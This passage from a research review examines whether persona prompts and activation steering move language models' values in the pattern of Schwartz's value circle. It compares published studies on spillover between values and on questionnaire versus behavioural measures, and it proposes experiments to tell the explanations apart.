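| Llama 3 8B, feature | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The reference graph did worse than useless. In all four rows, the traits it expected to change did so less often than the others.

This isn't a serious problem for the learned-structure reading, because the reference graph doesn't represent Schwartz's circle. Of its 17 traits, only achievement is one of the ten values, and the others include resilience, social cynicism and anxiety disorder. Schwartz's theory doesn't specify which value causes which, so the arrows are GPT-4o's guesses. The test also counts any change in a trait as a success, whether it rises or falls, so it can't distinguish a compatible value from an opposing one. Kang and colleagues show that two small models don't match GPT-4o's account of how a set of traits influence one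 another, a much narrower finding than their title question suggests.

But their data also show a problem with anchoring. A role prompt changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 traits in Gemma 2B and 7.7 in Llama 3 8B, while amplifying a single feature changed only about four in either model. Any persona seems to change many scores at once, just as personas changed GPT-4o's security score. A test of the learned structure is therefore cleaner without a persona.

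*Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) partly supports Schwartz's structure, using five value factors built for language models. Across its model subjects, the risk-taking factor correlates at 0.60 with self-direction, 0.58 with stimulation, 0.49 with hedonism, 0.24 with achievement and 0.16 with power, which is the order of the circle. The correlation then drops to −0.78 for security, followed by −0.72 for conformity and −0.57 for tradition. Risk-taking therefore reproduces the contrast between openness and conservation, but not the smooth transition from power to security. Another factor, rationality, doesn't correlate above 0.5 with any of Schwartz's values, so the circle may leave out something that distinguishes models from one another.

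### One experiment to separate the causes

Confusion and compliance probably both contribute, but neither can account for the full pattern. Similarity of meaning, recall of the theory and a learned structure remain plausible explanations. They are hard to tell apart with a prompt and a published questionnaire, because all three predict a circle in the answers.

The most informative single experiment would vary both how the values are moved and which questionnaire the model answers. In one model with open weights, the researcher would move each value in two ways, by using an anchor prompt and by adding a value direction to the activations with no anchor prompt. Each time, the model would answer both the PVQ-RR and a new questionnaire of 57 behavioural items that people have already tested. The table shows the results expected under each cause for the three most useful combinations.

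| Cause | Prompt, PVQ-RR | Prompt, new items | Added direction, new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | Circle | Little or no spillover | Little or no spillover |
| Confused neighbours | Neighbours rise, opposites don't fall | The same | The same |
| Recall of the items | Circle | Little or no spillover | Little or no spillover |
| Recall of the theory | Circle | Circle | Little or no spillover |
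| Compliance alone | Only the anchored value rises | Only the anchored value rises | Little change in any value |
| Learned structure | Circle | Circle | Circle |

The last column matters most because only a learned structure predicts a full circle there. The parts of this design already exist, since Han and colleagues have used unprompted directions to steer models on Schwartz's questionnaires, and *Steering Geometry* has measured spillover from one value to the others. The directions should come from replies to ordinary questions, with each reply used for only one value so that neighbouring values don't share examples. Spillover should be reported in both raw and centred scores.

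The explanations based on similar wording and on recall of the items predict the same results in the table. A paraphrased PVQ-RR would help tell them apart, because paraphrasing should weaken recall more than it weakens similarity in meaning. The experiment takes 4,332 answers for nineteen values, two ways of moving them, and two questionnaires of 57 items each. Using four anchor wordings and four directions per value, with each direction taken from a separate set of replies, brings the total to 17,328.

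A smaller test can come first, because Rozen and colleagues have released their models' answers and Pellert and colleagues' embedding correlations are easy to reproduce. A researcher can remove whatever the embeddings predict from both the human and the anchored correlations, then check whether the remainders agree over the 171 pairs of values. Shuffling the value labels shows how much agreement to expect by chance. If the remainders don't agree, the anchored models have reproduced only the part of the human pattern already present in the questionnaire's text, and the larger experiment should use new items from the start.

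## Whether an anchored profile carries over from the questionnaire to behaviour

An anchored model might follow the circle only when it answers Schwartz's questionnaire. After a power anchor, for example, it could rate achievement higher and universalism lower, yet give the same advice as before to a user considering a well-paid job at a polluting company.

Models have some habits of answering that seem specific to questionnaires. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variance in the scores. This component seems to partly reflect how readily a model endorses statements about feelings and bodily experiences, whatever trait the questionnaire is meant to measure. A value anchor tells the model to answer as a person, so it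 could change this habit as well as the model's values.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) points out that established questionnaires contain explicit cues about what they measure, so a model can recognize what is being tested and give the answer that seems expected. An anchored model could use the same cues to work out which items belong to which value.

To test whether an anchored profile carries over to behaviour, a researcher has to put the same anchor before a task other than a questionnaire and score all ten values there too. No published study does exactly this, but several do part of it.

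### Choices in realistic situations

For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) wrote 15,000 multiple-choice questions from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each question offers four actions, each expressing a different one of Schwartz's ten values. Ten models answered these questions and the PVQ-40 without anchors. Their questionnaire scores correlated at only 0.32 with the values they chose. For 47 people who did both tasks, the correlation was 0.41, so a weak link between stated values and choices isn't unique to models. A correlation over ten values has to reach 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.

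The options may explain part of the gap. The ten models' choices correlated with one another at 0.99 or more, and with people's average choices at 0.99, although individual people differed widely. This suggests that the actions written for some values were better advice than those written for others.

A second experiment comes closer to value anchoring. Huang and colleagues told four models to impersonate a person who strongly endorses a given value, and checked whether they chose the matching action. When simply asked which action fitted the value, the models were right 88.7% of the time, and they chose that action slightly less often when impersonating. The largest drop for any value was 6.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro on achievement. Guessing would give 25%, so the anchored value clearly carries over to choices. The experiment does not test spillover to other values, because every question included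 an action for the anchored value.

### Behaviour under each anchor

Yehudai and colleagues also asked whether anchored models behave like people who hold the same values. They first took yes-or-no statements about personality, religion, politics and ethics, 50 for each behaviour, and measured how often a model agreed with them under each of the ten anchors.

In Qwen3-235B, anchors from opposed higher-order groups produced negatively correlated answers. A model's default opinions affect its answers under every anchor, which pushes the correlations between groups upwards, so the anchors must have had enough influence to outweigh those opinions. Conservation and self-enhancement anchors also produced more agreement with conservative political statements than openness and self-transcendence anchors did, which fits human research.

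Yehudai and colleagues then gave the anchored models five tests that psychologists had already used on people. The last column shows the agreement score explained below, averaged over seven models.

| Test | Task | People it is compared with | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired charity game | Keep 15 shekels, or give them to a partner and trigger an equal donation to charity | 46 Israeli business students | 77.7 |
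| Everyday behaviour | Say how often one did each of 85 things in the past year | About 2,000 people in Italy, Poland, Russia and the US | 72.5 |
| Big Five personality | Rate 60 self-descriptions | 246 Israeli psychology students | 64.4 |
| Donation causes | Rate the likelihood of giving to nine kinds of cause | 1,318 Australian and American donors | 45.2 |
| Prosocialness | Rate 16 statements about helping and sharing | 585 young Italian adults | 39.1 |

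All five are still questionnaires. The everyday behaviour test asks a model how often it did certain things, although it has never done any of them. Its 85 behaviours were chosen to match Schwartz's nineteen values, so similar wording may partly explain a high score.

#### What the agreement score measures

Yehudai and colleagues correlate each of the ten values with each behaviour across all the runs of a model, then correlate the results with the same correlations from human studies. A score of 100 means the model's correlations rise and fall exactly in step with the human ones, even if they are much stronger or weaker.

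The score doesn't measure whether the circular profile carries over. To see why, suppose that every anchor produces the anchor-only profile, with no spillover at all. Let b(v) be the behaviour score under the anchor for value v, and let b̄ and s be the mean and standard deviation of the behaviour over n equally common anchors. The correlation between value v and the behaviour is then

(b(v) − b̄) / (s × √(n − 1)).

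The ten correlations are therefore proportional to the effects of the ten anchors on the behaviour. If a power anchor makes the model less generous and a benevolence anchor makes it more generous, in the same proportions as among people, a test with one behaviour score gives perfect agreement. The model could achieve this even if its questionnaire answers did not follow Schwartz's circle. The score only measures whether each anchor makes a model behave like people who prize that value.

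#### Results by model

The table shows the agreement scores when unanchored runs stand in for people without a dominant value. In the last column, the models' prompt had no anchor but included a PVQ-40 that an anchored model had filled in.

| Model | Charity game | Everyday behaviour | Big Five | Donation causes | Prosocialness | Average | Average, filled-in PVQ-40 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
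| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 74.4 | 54.9 | 44.3 | −4.1 | 45.8 | 18.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 59.6 | 60.1 | 64.9 | 36.9 | 35.9 | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 79.7 | 72.0 | 65.6 | 43.2 | 45.6 | 61.2 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.9 | 72.2 | 63.3 | 47.6 | 43.0 | 62.8 | 61.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.1 | 72.0 | 67.3 | 45.8 | 48.6 | 63.8 | 60.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 78.4 | 70.6 | 48.8 | 44.0 | 65.3 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 87.1 | 78.5 | 64.2 | 49.8 | 60.4 | 68.0 | 16.8 |

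The most striking result is Llama 3 8B's score of −4.1, which shows that its link between values and helpfulness is unrelated to the human one. The anchors do affect the model, since it scores 74.4 on everyday behaviour. It may describe itself as helpful whichever value it is anchored to, in which case small differences between anchors would determine the correlation.

Prosocialness is also a weak test for every model. It gives one behaviour score, so the agreement is calculated from only about ten pairs of numbers. With ten pairs, even Qwen's 60.4 is below the 63 needed for significance. Yehudai and colleagues mark it as highly significant, but their test treats redraws of the same runs as independent evidence. The charity game has the same problem, though most of its scores are above the threshold.

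Qwen's first place is uncertain too. In a second table, which compares ways of prompting, Qwen averages 56.4 with the same kind of anchor, and four other models do better. Most other models' averages barely change between the two tables.

Among the seven models, those with more human-like value maps did not behave more like humans. The rank correlation between a model's similarity to the human value map and its average in the table above is −0.14. Mixtral, for example, has the second-best map and the second-worst behaviour score. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but these results don't justify inferring one from the other.

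The last column comes closest to testing whether a profile carries over, because the prompt contains only the profile. Three models hardly used it, while Llama 3 70B and both GPT-OSS models did about as well as with an ordinary anchor. For these last three models, 40 ratings were enough to suggest what kind of person to play. However, the ratings came with the questionnaire's items, which describe in plain words what each person wants. Repeating the test with only the ratings for the other values would show whether a model can infer the anchored value's priority from the rest of the circle.

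### Steering with examples

The studies above score behaviour tests, not the ten values. *Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) scores all ten values before and after a prompt, so it can measure spillover. Its "tax" is how much the other values move when a prompt changes one.

Chen and Shen wrote 264 everyday scenes set in 12 countries. For each scene and each of 56 narrower values, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that suppresses it, which gives 29,568 items. A model judges each action on a five-point scale, and they convert the judgements into scores from −1 to 1 for Schwartz's ten values.

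Chen and Shen's prompt names and defines a value, then shows two, four or eight examples of decisions that consistently reinforce or suppress it. The gain is the change in the targeted value's average score, and they treat a negative gain as a failure. The table gives the gains with two, four and eight examples, in that order.

| Target | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3 4B |
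|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security, reinforced | 0.08, 0.02, 0.05 | 0.07, 0.14, 0.09 | 0.20, 0.24, 0.20 | 0.14, 0.12, 0.16 |
| Power, suppressed | 0.06, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.09, 0.08 | 0.22, 0.26, 0.23 | 0.07, 0.09, 0.09 |
| Hedonism, suppressed | 0.34, 0.42, 0.44 | 0.05, 0.02, 0.06 | 0.76, 0.65, 0.83 | 0.41, 0.39, 0.45 |
| Stimulation, suppressed | 0.35, 0.55, 0.51 | −0.11, −0.18, −0.14 | 0.32, 0.40, 0.38 | 0.52, 0.50, 0.56 |

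GPT-4o-mini moved the wrong way on stimulation with every number of examples. In additional runs, universalism also moved the wrong way for GPT-4o-mini with two examples (−0.09) and for DeepSeek with four (−0.04). More examples didn't reliably help. Fine-tuning didn't always help either. Training Qwen3 4B to favour security lowered security by an average of 0.12 to 0.15, depending on the method, although prompting had raised it.

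To measure co-movement, Chen and Shen calculate how much each value's score shifts on each sample and correlate the shifts for every pair of values. They summarize the 90 entries for pairs of different values in a single number, nVAT. If r is the typical size of a correlation, then

nVAT = √(90 × r² / 10) = 3r.

The sum must exclude each value's correlation with itself, because nVAT would otherwise be at least 1. The reported nVAT scores lie between 0.09 and 0.15, so by this formula a typical correlation is only about 0.03 to 0.05. On these judgements, values hardly move together, whichever value the prompt targets.

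Chen and Shen conclude that the co-movement reflects Schwartz's circle, because the values with the most co-movement sit next to each other on it. Conformity, tradition and security come up most often. But the measure squares the correlations, so two values that rise together score the same as two that move in opposite directions. Chen and Shen also note that the strongest links often join values far apart on the circle, which fits Schwartz's theory only if those links are negative. Averaging the signed correlations by circular distance would show whether the co-movement follows the circle, and they have released the data and code.

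### Two anchors at once

In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had ten models answer 500 questions in free text. They used Rozen and colleagues' anchor but added a strength, from "strongly rejects" to "strongly values". Another model, Gemma 3 27B, then scored each reply from −10 to 10 on the targeted value by ranking it against reference texts with known scores.

They also anchored two values at once, and the circle makes a clear prediction for this case. If the two effects simply add up, the shift in one value is

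s₁ + s₂ × cos(36° × d),

where s₁ is the strength of its own instruction, s₂ is the strength of the other instruction, and d is the distance between the two values.

Benevolence and universalism are one step apart on Schwartz's circle. If the prompt asks for strength 2 on benevolence and 1 on universalism, the predicted shifts are nearly equal, at 2.81 and 2.62, because each value lifts the other. Without this spillover, they would be 2 and 1. Kim and colleagues found that the shifts for similar pairs roughly followed the requested ratio. That seems closer to the prediction without spillover, though the comparison is rough because scores for different values aren't on a common scale.

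The predictions differ more for opposed values. Conformity and hedonism are four steps apart on the circle, so with spillover, strongly rejecting both should give −2 + 1.62 = −0.38 for each, almost no change. Kim and colleagues expected both to fall equally, as they would without spillover. Neither prediction held, because one value dropped sharply while the other fell only a little or even rose. Kim and colleagues describe conformity as dominating hedonism.

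This uneven trade-off may reflect the individual values more than the conflict between them. When Kim and colleagues anchored one value at a time, conformity hardly moved in either direction, while hedonism was easy to raise but hard to lower. Two values that respond so differently on their own are unlikely to have equal influence when they conflict. Researchers should therefore subtract the effects of the single anchors before interpreting a pair.

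Results from prompts with five values matched the circle more closely. The value that the prompt endorsed most strongly dominated the reply and also strengthened the values next to it on the circle. When the prompt strongly endorsed universalism and strongly rejected benevolence, benevolence came out near neutral. Conformity, which lies three steps from universalism, could fall even when the prompt mildly endorsed it.

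The study's best evidence of spillover comes from a smaller experiment. Face, or public image, lies between power and security in the nineteen-value circle. Kim and colleagues prompted models with power and security, without mentioning face, and measured face. It scored 3.9 when the prompt rejected the two values and 7.6 when it endorsed them. Naming face directly gave 5.1 and 7.6, so prompting with its two neighbours changed the score more. Humility responded less, rising from 4.0 to 5.9 when the prompt used conformity and benevolence, compared with 2.5 to 6.7 when it named humility. The experiment tested only compatible values, so it can't show whether opposing values fall.

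### Generated text and actions

Abbo and Belpaeme (2025), in *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, ran a simpler test on conversation. A 13-billion-parameter model continued 1,000 everyday dialogues, once with a neutral prompt and once for each value with a prompt that named the value and asked for a reply that "aligns with the value". A classifier checked whether the end of the dialogue expressed the value. The score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is higher when replies add or keep the value and lower when they lose it or never express it. It rose from 0.57 with the neutral prompt to 0.83 with the value prompts.

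Every value improved, self-direction the most (0.46) and conformity the least (0.10). Conformity's small gain matches Kim and colleagues' finding that it is hard to move. The classifier is only moderately accurate (F1 of 0.66 on its own test set), so some of these differences could be classifier errors. Abbo and Belpaeme scored only the value that each prompt named, and suggest measuring the others in future work. They could do this by running the classifier for all ten values on the 10,000 replies they already have.

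Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, added the names of values to items from the 21-item PVQ and compared how much each name changed the answer. Names unrelated to an item usually had more influence than the relevant one, and they concluded that the models weren't steerable to Schwartz's values. The finding is now mainly of historical interest, since full anchors have moved questionnaire scores in many models. The test also compared the sizes of effects, so if the name of an opposing value lowered a rating a long way, that would count against the model, even though Schwartz's circle predicts it.

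An anchor can have a strong but crude effect on a model's actions. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) gave value prompts to agents that shop and book on websites. The prompts shifted their purchases toward options that fitted the value, but the agents tended to stop searching at the first item they could justify, and one agent justified organic milk as innovative.

*Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a similar example. GPT-4o played an IT worker with a self-direction score of 0.9 out of 1 and a varying hedonism score, and decided how to spend an evening after work. It chose the gym almost every time when hedonism was 0.5 or lower, and 93% of the time at 0.6. This one illustrative case shows how a dominant value can override the secondary priorities that the circle describes.

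### A procedure for checking

These studies supply most of the materials for a direct test, which adds two tasks to the questionnaire and scores all ten values on each.

1. Prepare twelve conditions, namely ten anchors, no anchor, and "Answer as a person" with no value. Use the same wording for all three tasks, but start a new conversation for each, so that the model can't copy its questionnaire answers into its choices.
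2. Give the PVQ-RR and score it for the ten values.
3. Give Huang and colleagues' scenario questions, but only those without an action for the anchored value. Each value appears in two of the five questions written for every situation, so 9,000 of the 15,000 remain for each anchor. If a power-anchored model has to choose between achievement, tradition, self-direction and universalism, the circle predicts achievement. A random 1,000 questions per anchor is enough to estimate how often the model picks each value, to within a standard error of about two percentage points.
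4. Ask 100 ordinary questions in each condition and have a separate model score every reply for all ten values without seeing the anchor. Tell it to ignore sentences that merely name a value. Ranking replies against reference texts is safer than asking for a number. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models disagreed on whether a text supported or opposed a value for 48% of texts when they gave direct ratings, and for 29% when they ranked.
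5. Subtract the scores in the "Answer as a person" condition from the anchored ones. Leave out the anchored value and plot the other nine shifts by circular distance, separately for each task and anchor.
6. For each anchor, correlate the nine questionnaire shifts with the nine shifts in the choices and in the free text.

The free-text part requires 1,200 replies and 12,000 value scores for each model. If the questionnaire shifts decline with distance from the anchor and the other two sets of shifts don't, the circular pattern is specific to the questionnaire. If all three decline but correlate weakly, the model may still be doing about as well as people, whose questionnaire scores correlated with their scenario choices at only 0.41. To get a proper benchmark for the shifts, researchers could give a few dozen people the same questionnaire and scenarios before and after a task that promotes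 one value, such as Maio and colleagues' made-up rankings.
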